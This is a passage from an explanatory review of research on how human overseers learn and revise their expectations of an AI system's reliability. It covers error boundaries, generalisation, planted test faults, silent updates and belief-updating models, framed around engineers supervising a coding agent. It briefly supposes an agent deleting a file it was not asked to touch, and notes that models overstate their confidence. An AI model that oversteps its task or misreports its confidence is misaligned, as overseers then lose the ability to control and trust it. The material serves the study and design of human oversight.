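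The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting pays on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. With a clean boundary, accepting outside the error region earns 4 cents. With errors on both sides, it earns an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so even a player who understood the boundary perfectly would have had little reason to act on it. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which probably makes learning in the other conditions look better than it was.

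A complicated AI can still behave predictably. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a concept that came readily to mind and formed a single idea, and applied it as they would. When any of these conditions failed, they averaged 54%, barely better than guessing.

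People could predict some algorithms that used large language models, but couldn't predict some simple word counts because nobody thought of them. If the same is true of errors, an engineer could learn fairly quickly that an AI fails on database changes, but might never notice a boundary between successes and failures that follows no familiar category.

### Generalising from one answer to another

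Unlike players of CAJA, who see the same few kinds of object repeatedly, users of a language model see it answer a handful of questions and must guess how it will do on very different ones. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function. It takes a question, the model's answer, and a second question, and returns the person's belief that the model will get the second question right.

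Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions produced no revision, because someone who sees a model answer a question about a television sitcom learns nothing about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program during the survey to pick out pairs likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task.

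Revisions were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey data, distinguished pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not with an AUC of 0.81. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline given only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. BERT also gave revisions a higher average probability after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.32).

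An examiner could use such a program to guess which wrong conclusions overseers will draw from the work they have seen, and then ask about those. But the program predicts what people in general will conclude, and a particular engineer may conclude something else.

These generalisations can lead a more capable model to make more errors in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question, but a user may correctly use the first only for arithmetic and trust the second with all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model answers every question it is given correctly, while the second gets a third of them wrong.

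They then used BERT's estimates of human beliefs to compare eight language models. GPT-4 matched human expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, for a person who would rely on a model whenever its chance of success seemed above 50%. It came last, with 0.379, when the person demanded 99%, although the spread was small. The best model at that threshold, the much weaker Alpaca, scored only 0.392. GPT-4 answers the first question correctly more often, so people become more optimistic about its other answers, including those it will get wrong.

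The 99% result is easy to overstate. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and the calculation adjusts for the number of those questions. A score near 0.38 means that people gave those questions, on average, about a 62% chance of a right answer. GPT-4's users would have failed to foresee a slightly larger share of its errors, but it made fewer errors. The models are also old, and nobody in the survey had worked with the ones that Vafa and colleagues ranked.

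Later experiments have looked for the rule people follow when they generalise. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for an AI. They took 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success had no relation to human difficulty and paid people to predict its results. Participants still predicted less success on problems that were harder for humans, though the decline was about half as steep as when participants predicted another person's results. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem also lowered expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

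People can keep such beliefs despite a lot of feedback. In another of their experiments, people assigned 60 problems to either humans or an AI and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% to 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% to 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. At the end, 34% of participants gave every problem to the AI when it had a name and a conversational manner, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented the same AI as a "black box". Giving everything to the AI meant only about one fewer success in 20 problems, so some participants may not have cared much, but that can't easily explain why the presentation made a difference.

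*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of this pattern. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

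The two findings are compatible because an average bid measures the overall level of a person's expectations, which can stay the same while the person revises where they think the error boundary lies. Bids also reflect more than beliefs about the tool. For a person who doesn't mind risk, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success, far below the 90% that the group with one error had just seen. Participants may have disliked gambling, or doubted the instructions they had to write for the tool. This is a reason for examiners to ask people for the probability directly as well as observing their bids.

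People also project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted which options GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. An overseer could make the same mistake when predicting, for example, whether an agent will ask for permission before acting.

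Examiners should be just as careful about generalising from a few tests of the AI. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that language models' performance varied widely between tasks defined on the same dataset, and that subject expertise did not explain the variation. If an examiner has tested the agent on one kind of database change but scores the engineer's forecasts for another kind, the examiner may be the one who holds a mistaken model of the agent.

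### Perceived ability and perceived difficulty

When an engineer expects the agent to fail on a task, the engineer may think poorly of the agent or may think the task is hard. Item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, offers a way to separate the two. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly and colleagues applied it to people's estimates of an AI's score. Their model is

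expected score = f(a − d)

where a is the ability that the person attributes to the AI, d is the difficulty that the problems seem to pose for it, and f turns the difference into a number of correct answers, with some noise.

A single estimate can't separate perceived ability (a) from perceived difficulty (d), because raising both by the same amount leaves the expected score unchanged. They can be separated by comparing several people's estimates for several problem sets. Suppose one person expects the AI to get 9 out of 12 problems right on one set and 6 on another, and a second person expects 11 and 8. In the model, the gap between the people reflects a difference in perceived ability, and the gap between the sets reflects a difference in perceived difficulty.

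Kelly and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI or another person. Without feedback, they placed the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average and the other person only 0.8 points above. The two thirds of participants who saw the true scores after each set revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

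The model fitted participants' predictions better when it included a separate AI ability for each topic, so participants noticed strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the true correlations were similar for AIs and people. Their estimates for the separate topics stayed too close to the overall average, even after four rounds of feedback on each topic. This resembles the engineer in the coding example who gives 90% for everything. A question about the overall rate would miss this error.

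The participants were online workers judging trivia answers, and the AIs were language models from 2022 or earlier. People now have far more experience with these systems, so the size of the initial overestimate may have changed. The method of separating ability from difficulty does not depend on which models are used.

### How an AI's wording affects predictions

In these experiments, people predicted the AI's success mostly from its record. Overseers often judge work by how convincing it looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer), which participants did not see.

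The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for three models, while participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that participants' estimates were further from the true frequency of correct answers than the models' confidence was. For the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

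The overestimate partly depends on which questions the researchers chose. They picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left accuracy between 50% and 63%. Someone with an accurate impression of a model from easier questions would have overestimated its accuracy on these. The discrimination gap is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because it concerns which answers people doubted, not how many.

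Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, as they should. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Overseers can therefore predict poorly because of how the AI reports its work, and better reports might correct their predictions.

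That remedy depends on the AI estimating its own reliability well, because an overseer who adopts the AI's stated confidence also adopts any errors in it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average. Accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% of questions right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103.

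### Planted test cases

An examiner can also test overseers without asking them anything, by slipping cases with known answers into their ordinary work. Airport security has done this for years with threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag, and the screener should raise the alarm. Real threats are so rare that screeners' detection could hardly be scored without these added images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require the system and airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats.

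One or two misses are weak evidence of how well a screener detects threats. If a screener detects 80% of planted threats overall, the rate over 20 images will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and over 100 images by about 4. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling many results, using a large and representative library of images, and allowing for how hard each image is. Someone also has to collect and analyse the results. After finding that some airports had failed to report test data over fiscal years 2009 to 2014, the US audit office GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit complete results and that the national screening agency analyse them.

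Even a reliable hit rate measures how often people detect a target, not how common they expect it to be. A screener may miss a knife because of inexperience, a cluttered bag or tiredness. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. That fall does not show that the screeners had changed their beliefs about how common knives are.

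To test an overseer's model of an AI, the examiner has to plant faults and also ask for predictions. Suppose the examiner plants faults in routine edits and database changes, and asks the engineer to estimate the chance that each change is correct before opening any of them. If the engineer gives a faulty database change a 98% chance and approves it unread, that expectation probably caused the miss. If the engineer gives it 54%, opens it and still misses the fault, the examiner should look at attention or skill. If the engineer gives it 54% and approves it unread, the cause may be a deadline.

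Planted faults can also distort the expectations they are meant to test. If the agent gets 96% of changes right, the engineer should skip reviews. If the examiner then plants faults in another 3 of every 100 changes, the engineer sees a success rate of 93% and may sensibly start reviewing everything. The examiner can limit this by telling the engineer afterwards which faults were planted. The examiner must also remove any planted fault that the engineer approves, because the fault is real, unlike the knife in an airport's projected image.

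### Interruptions, unstated expectations and recognisable tests

Asking for a forecast before every change would slow engineers down, and they would probably start giving the same number each time. Cabrera and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue, in which people who see messages continuously begin to ignore them. An examiner who asks about one change in fifty would still collect 20 forecasts from 1,000 changes. That is enough to reveal a 44-point error about database changes if the examiner chooses the cases by type, but too few to track a small shift from week to week.

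Asking people to predict an AI's output can also change what they think about. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) compared people who predicted an AI's output with people who made real decisions with its help. Predicting directed participants' attention to the AI, and they preferred a different style of explanation than when they were making decisions. An engineer who has just estimated the chance of a fault may review the change more carefully than usual, so even an honest forecast may be a poor guide to reviews where nobody asks for one.

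The movement experiments showed that people can act on expectations they can't report. Asking for forecasts of particular cases partly avoids this problem, because people can make them without knowing what rule they are using. In the feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues, a few participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly even though the rule they described did not match the algorithm. An examiner who had asked only for the rule would have wrongly concluded that these participants didn't understand the algorithm. But a forecast is still a deliberate judgement, so it can differ from the expectation a person acts on. An engineer may give the AI a 54% chance of success when asked, yet still skim a database change that looks like the last ten.

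Planted cases avoid this difficulty only while people can't recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible combinations of bag and object. Screeners who learn to spot the artefacts could score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Similarly, faults an examiner writes by hand may stand out from a coding agent's own mistakes. Reusing the agent's real faults would reduce this risk, but after an update those old faults may no longer resemble the ones the engineer needs to catch.

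## Experiments in which the system changes: how fast beliefs follow

In most of those prediction experiments, the AI stayed the same while people learned about it. But a provider can change a coding agent overnight, and an engineer who isn't told can detect the change only from the agent's results. Those results limit how fast the engineer's expectations can sensibly change, and a short calculation gives the limit.

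### How much evidence a change leaves

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 95% to 85%. Its error rate rises from 5% to 15%, so an error is three times as likely after the change as before it. A success is 0.85/0.95, or 0.895, times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are amounts of evidence that add up from one output to the next, in units called nats. Each error counts 1.099 nats in favour of a change and each success counts 0.111 nats against it. Once the agent has changed, the average checked output provides

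0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111 = 0.070 nats

Gathering evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 (ln 20, or 3.0 nats) takes about 43 checked outputs. An engineer who checks one output in ten therefore needs about 430 outputs. An engineer who checks none gets no evidence until a failure is discovered some other way.

Chance matters a good deal in a sample this small. In 43 outputs the engineer should find six or seven errors instead of the usual two, but about one time in five there will be four or fewer. Four errors would leave the evidence almost evenly balanced between the old error rate and the new one.

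Evidence of 20 to 1 makes the engineer 20 to 1 confident that the system changed only if they already gave a change a 50% chance. An engineer who gave it a 1% chance starts at odds of 1 to 99 and needs evidence of 1,980 to 1 to become equally confident, which is 7.6 nats, or 108 checked outputs. If a credible notice first raised that 1% to 50%, the engineer would need 65 fewer checks.

The number of checks also depends on the kind of change:

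| Change in success rate | Evidence per check (nats) | Checks to be 20 to 1 sure, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 0.070 | 43 | 108 |
| 85% to 95% | 0.051 | 59 | 150 |
| 95% to 45% | 0.983 | 3 | 8 |

An improvement takes longer to notice than an equal decline. The last row matters most for oversight, because a small overall decline can hide a large decline on one type of task. If a fifth of the agent's work consists of database changes, and its success rate on them drops from 95% to 45%, its overall rate falls from 95% to 85%. An engineer who counts errors without sorting them by task type needs about 43 checks to notice the decline, while one who looks at database changes separately needs to check about three of those changes, and one who checks only routine edits will never notice it.

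A long good record can slow the engineer down further. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* gives the best rule for judging which of two sources is producing a stream of noisy data when the source may switch at any moment:

L(n) = ψ(L(n − 1), H) + LLR(n)

Here L is the person's belief, expressed as log odds, LLR is the evidence from the latest observation, and H is the hazard rate, the chance of a switch at each step. The function ψ determines how much of the old belief the person carries forward. Someone who thinks a switch is impossible carries forward all of it. If that person has checked 200 outputs from an agent with a 95% success rate, they have about 10 nats of evidence for 95% over 85%. If the rate then falls to 85%, they need about 144 more checks to get back to even odds. Someone who expects occasional switches never becomes so certain, and recovers sooner.

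These figures assume that the engineer knows both success rates in advance, catches every error in the outputs they check and keeps a perfect count. Real overseers will usually need more checks, unless they change their minds on less evidence than they should.

### Learning faster after a surprise

Psychologists often describe learning of this kind with a delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

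The learning rate α is the share of each prediction error that the person corrects, as b was in the movement experiments. A fixed rate is a poor compromise because a low one makes people slow to notice a change and a high one makes them overreact to chance outcomes. Someone who thinks an AI is right 95% of the time and learns at a rate of 0.39 would lower that estimate to 58% after seeing a single mistake.

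People do adjust how fast they update their beliefs. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which would bring a reward. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants had the unstable period first. In either order, participants gave more weight to the latest outcome when the odds kept changing. Their average learning rates came close to those of a Bayesian learner, a program that makes the best possible use of the outcomes to estimate both the odds and how often they change.

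The program's behaviour shows that even ideal learning takes time. Fifteen trials after the chance of blue had dropped from 75% to 20%, it still assigned substantial probability to nothing having changed. After 25 more trials it had settled on the new odds, but it now assigned a higher probability to further changes and would have reacted faster to the next one. By analogy, overseers might respond slowly to the first silent update of an agent that has behaved consistently for a year, and faster to later ones.

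A small study, *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, found the same pattern, with average learning rates of 0.39 when nothing changed, 0.55 when changes were rare and 0.75 when they were frequent. These rates are very high, and they vary too much with the setting for any single figure to represent how fast people learn.

Nassar and colleagues (2010) studied how the learning rate rises after individual surprises. *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* uses a rule of this kind for a task in which people track the position of a target:

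α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × (1 − υ)

Ω is the probability that a change has just happened, and υ is the learner's confidence in the current estimate. With υ = 0.9 and no sign of a change, α is 0.1. If an observation is so far from what the learner expected that Ω jumps to 0.8, α rises to 0.82 and the learner largely discards the old estimate.

One observation can do this because a position can be very far off. When an overseer records only whether the output was right or wrong, a single error is seldom that surprising. The overseer would learn more by looking at the kind of error. If an agent deletes a file it was not asked to touch, and has never done so before, the overseer may learn more from that one event than from a month of success rates.

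### When people overreact and when they underreact

People can learn faster when the world is unstable and still misjudge how strongly a particular sign indicates change. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this with coloured balls. A computer drew from a "red" bin, which might hold 60% red balls and 40% blue, and before each draw it could switch permanently to a bin with the proportions reversed. Participants knew the proportions and the chance of a switch, which was enough information to calculate the right answer. In two of the three experiments they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and in the other they predicted the colour of the next ball.

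The right reaction to a blue ball depends heavily on the system that produced it. If the bins are split 60/40 and the chance of a switch is 2%, a blue ball on the first draw should raise that chance to only 3%. If the bins are split 90/10 and the chance of a switch is 10%, the same ball should raise it to 50%. A person who answers 20% both times has overreacted in the first case and underreacted in the second.

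Massey and Wu found this pattern in all three experiments and called it system neglect. People respond mainly to the signal and too little to how reliable it is or how often the system changes. They overreact most often when the system is stable and its signals are noisy, and underreact most often when it is unstable and its signals are precise. The hypothesis is about relative tendencies, so it would also fit people who overreacted in every condition, as long as they overreacted most when the system was stable and its signals noisy.

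It extends a finding by Griffin and Tversky about how people weigh evidence in a world that doesn't change. Suppose a coin is biased 70% towards either heads or tails. People find 4 heads in 5 flips more convincing evidence of a bias towards heads than 32 in 60, but the longer run is stronger evidence. The odds depend on the surplus of heads over tails. A surplus of 3 in the short run makes the odds of a bias towards heads about 13 to 1, and a surplus of 4 in the long run makes them about 30 to 1. An overseer could make the same mistake by taking one bad afternoon more seriously than a whole quarter in which the AI did slightly worse than usual.

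Overseeing an agent usually resembles the stable and noisy case, because updates are rare compared with outputs and an ordinary error is only weak evidence that the agent has changed. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent's success rate has fallen from 95% to 85%, two errors in a row should raise that probability to about 8%. System neglect predicts that many people will put it higher. The situation is closer to the other extreme after an announced release that might have broken database changes. If the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the success rate on those changes has dropped to 45%, one failed database change should raise that probability to 92%. Here, system neglect predicts that people will put it lower.

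No study has tested either prediction with AI agents, and even if both hold, people's actions may not follow their estimates. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, which applies system neglect to pricing, models both people's attitudes to risk and their judgement of whether a change has occurred. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, still describe the pattern of over- and underreaction as systematic two decades after the original experiments.

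### Beliefs about an AI that stay put

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the AI's accuracy changed greatly, but the task changed with it. The 240 participants worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw whether the AI had been right, and then estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

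Participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of a task, they began the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Outside the laboratory, an AI that is good at one thing is often good at another, so some carry-over is reasonable. The scripted accuracies removed that connection, but participants had no way of knowing this.

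Within each task, participants revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have. The correct revision was calculated partly from what participants said, before each task, they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer, which shows how firmly they held their starting estimate. If someone holds a 60% estimate as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers, a wrong answer should lower it by 0.6/10, or 6 points. Participants' estimates, whether right or wrong, strongly predicted whether they let the AI answer.

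An average like that can be the same for two people who revise their estimates very differently. Suppose the evidence calls for a 4-point revision every round. One person moves 2 points each time, and another moves the full 4 points half the time and doesn't move otherwise. Both average 2 points per round, half of what the evidence calls for.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the same data to separate the two. Participants left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of rounds. The slope comparing actual revisions with those the evidence called for was 0.494 overall, but 0.949 when participants did change their estimate, close to the ideal value of 1. Participants were more likely to revise when there was a bigger gap between what they expected and what they saw.

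The higher figure leaves out every round in which people should have changed their estimate and didn't. It also makes someone who saves up three small revisions and reports them together look more responsive than they are. It therefore doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. An unchanged estimate is just as hard to interpret, because the person may have learned nothing, may have shifted by two points and not bothered to move the slider, or may be tired of being asked.

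Some participants never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in any of the 30 rounds, even though its answers departed from their expectations about as much as from the other participants' (0.443 against 0.446 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both groups started about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. Those who never changed their estimates were still 30 points away at the end, while the others had narrowed the gap to 21.

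Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways in which revision can fail. People may not change their reported belief, may change it too little, or may change it without changing how much they rely on the system. In the third case, an engineer might say that the agent is right only 85% of the time but still skip reviews. Their analysis measures changes in reported beliefs but does not establish how often reliance stays the same after such a change. They also tried to match each participant's ten estimates in a task to one of 18 possible learning rules. In simulations where they knew the correct rule, their method identified it at most 60% of the time, and less than 10% of the time for several rules. Ten forecasts from an engineer would therefore be enough to show that an expectation is wrong, but would seldom reveal how the engineer learns.

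### What accuracy figures change

If people are slow to learn from outcomes, a provider could tell them how accurate the AI is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested the effect of such information in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the messages a person receives, here an AI's recommendations.) Their 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. Half the participants knew nothing about the assistant's accuracy. The other half was told that it was right about 76% of the time, and each recommendation came with a reminder that it correctly identified 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under.

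The figures slightly changed what participants said about the AI. At the end, the two groups gave nearly the same average estimate of how often it had been right, 68% and 67%. The informed group's estimate of the AI's accuracy when it recommended "over 21" was 5.8 points higher than the other group's, and closer to the truth. The difference for "under 21" was smaller and not statistically significant. The two groups revised their estimates of people's ages in similar ways.

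Both groups changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident judgment. Participants who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, and 2.5% on average, raised it to 32% when the AI disagreed. Those who had been just below 50% rose by only about 8 points. According to the published rates, an "over 21" recommendation is 2.8 times (0.83/0.30) as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under. If the AI's errors were independent of the participant's, the recommendation should have raised 2.5% to about 7% and 45% to about 69%, so the unsure participants should have moved more. Some of the participants at 2.5% were probably less certain than their slider settings suggested, which would explain part of the jump, but not why people who were openly unsure made so little use of an adviser that was right more often than they were.

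The AI in this experiment never changed, so the result is only indirect evidence about how people revise their beliefs. It does suggest that a release note with a new accuracy figure could correct what overseers say about an agent without changing how they handle its work. Participants in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues made better decisions in some tasks after learning which subgroups an AI did badly on. They could use that information to decide which cases to doubt, which isn't possible with an overall figure or with two rates that apply equally to every face.

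### When a more accurate AI hurts the team

An update can make an AI more accurate overall but shift its errors to cases people have stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues tested this with CAJA, the assembly-line game in which players learn when to accept the recommendations of an AI called Marvin. Players completed 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the 75th. For one group, Marvin continued to make errors on the same kind of object. For a second group, it made errors on only a subset of those objects, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third group, it made new errors on objects it had previously judged correctly.

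Players in the third group earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn his error boundary again. The compatible update raised earnings. A player who knew the old boundary accepted 80% of recommendations, all of them right, and earned an average of 3.2 cents a round. If all of the new Marvin's errors, 15% of objects, fell among those the player accepts, the average would drop to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents, until the player noticed. With a compatible update, a player who noticed nothing would still earn 3.2 cents and would miss only an extra 0.2 cents from trusting Marvin a little more.

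These players saw each mistaken acceptance immediately in their score, but an engineer who has stopped reviewing routine edits has no such immediate feedback, so new errors in those edits could continue for much longer.

To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for an update:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

A compatibility score (C) of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. Suppose the old version got 80 cases in 100 right and the new one gets 85. If the new version's 15 errors all fall on cases that the old one also got wrong, C is 1. If they all fall on cases that the old one got right, C is 65/80, or 0.81, although the new version's accuracy is the same. The researchers retrained six classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, for tasks that included predicting deaths in hospital, reoffending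 and credit risk. All six became more accurate. The classifier for deaths in hospital, mentioned earlier, had the lowest compatibility score, 0.40, and the highest was 0.76.

A developer can calculate this score without knowing anything about the users, which makes it practical, but it counts a new error the same whether everybody checks that kind of case or nobody does. A developer who knew which cases overseers had stopped checking could give errors on those cases more weight, and an examiner could use the same information to decide what to ask overseers about after the update.

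The score also suggests a way to train better updates. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = L + λ × D

The penalty D, which they call dissonance, equals L on the cases the old version got right and zero on the rest. With λ = 1, a new error on a case the old version got right counts double. They also considered training the new version to imitate the old one's outputs, but this pushes it to copy the old mistakes too. In their tests, developers could gain a fair amount of compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, after which each further gain required a larger loss.

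A language model's answers are often neither simply right nor simply wrong, and their quality depends partly on the prompt. An update can therefore make a user's prompting habits obsolete without adding an error to any fixed list of test cases. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which prompts that worked well with one version of a model did worse or failed with the next.

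### Adjusting instructions to a better model

Jahani and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of a better model depends on such adjustments. In December 2023 they asked people to write prompts for an image generator to reproduce a picture as closely as possible. The 1,893 participants whose results they analysed each made at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the best fifth. Each participant used one of three systems without knowing which: the older DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another model silently rewrote the prompts.

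People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This gave 51% of the improvement, which is what a user would gain without changing their prompts. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote when working with the better model. Those prompts were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew with each attempt. They did no better than the other prompts when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2, so people had learned what DALL-E 3 in particular could use, rather than simply how to write better prompts.

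No participant switched models during the experiment. Each learned one model from scratch, so the "adaptation" is a difference between two groups of people. Someone with a year's experience of DALL-E 2 might adjust faster than a newcomer, or might keep writing short prompts out of habit. The 49% is an estimate of what a user would lose by never adjusting, with considerable uncertainty (p = 0.024), and it doesn't measure how long adjusting takes.

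The replay method would suit oversight, however. An examiner could take the instructions and checks that an engineer used with the old agent, run them with the new one, and compare the results with those of the engineer's current practice. If the results match and a better practice is available, the engineer has probably not adjusted. This method requires no questions or slider, and it also catches habits the engineer couldn't describe.

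The third group shows how a change outside the main model can worsen results. Silently rewriting participants' prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often because it added details that the participant had not asked for. Participants saw only their own prompt and a disappointing picture, so they could easily have blamed their own wording.

### Towards a speed of revision

None of these experiments measures how quickly people who supervise current AI agents revise their beliefs about them. The closest evidence is in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After every ship, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the adviser would be right about the next one. The adviser's reliability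 changed without warning. In some conditions it went from 95% to 55% and back, and in others it fell from 90% to 30%, 50% or 70% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%.

Estimates followed the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. They also fluctuated with the adviser's latest success or failure. Strickland and colleagues compared eight accounts of how people might have formed these estimates. A delta rule with two learning rates did best in seven of the eight conditions. Under this rule, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, normally relies on the slow one, and switches to the fast one when the two differ by enough. The average slow learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the average fast ones from 0.11 to 0.44.

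At those rates, the slow estimate moves halfway to a new reliability after 17 to 69 observed outcomes, and the fast estimate after one to six. For an engineer who checks one output in ten, the slow range would be 170 to 690 outputs. This probably understates the delay, because the students were shown the correct answer and had to state their belief every time, and an engineer gets neither prompt.

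Participants differed a great deal. In the condition where reliability dropped from 90% to 70%, a model with no learning fit best for 47% of the participants who had a clear best-fitting model. The method favours simple models, so some of these people may have learned a little. They may also have had good reason not to react. Participants saw 40 ships before the adviser recovered. A perfect observer who initially thought a drop as likely as not would need about 20 ships to reach 20-to-1 odds that it had happened, but one who initially gave it a 1% chance would need 49.

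Even the slow rate can be too fast for some decisions. The engineer described earlier should skip reviews only if the agent is right more than 95% of the time. Suppose the engineer correctly believes the rate is 97% and learns at a rate of 0.03. If the agent falls to 87%, the engineer's estimate will on average drop below 95% after about eight checks, which is fairly prompt. But a single error by an unchanged agent would lower the estimate from 97% to 94.1%, and the engineer would needlessly go back to reviewing everything. An examiner who saw the reviews resume could not tell from that alone whether the engineer had noticed a real decline or reacted to one of the errors that an unchanged agent makes 3% of the time.

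## Algorithms that recover a person's model from their actions

An examiner who sees only that the engineer has gone back to reviewing everything has to infer the belief behind that action. Researchers in robotics, neuroscience and education have written algorithms for this, all based on the idea that an action that looks poor in the real world may be nearly optimal in the world the person believes in. Someone who has the two buttons of a remote control mixed up will press the wrong one nearly every time. An observer who assumes this person knows the buttons will conclude that they are careless or want to go the other way.

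Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, usually takes the person's model of the world as given. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists independently developed closely related mathematics for estimating people's preferences from their choices over time. Most of the algorithms below instead start with what the person wants and infer how that person thinks the world works.

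### Inverse soft Q-learning

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents inverse soft Q-learning, an algorithm for recovering a person's believed dynamics, meaning their beliefs about which state of the world will follow each action. The algorithm needs only a record of the person's actions and the states in which they took them.

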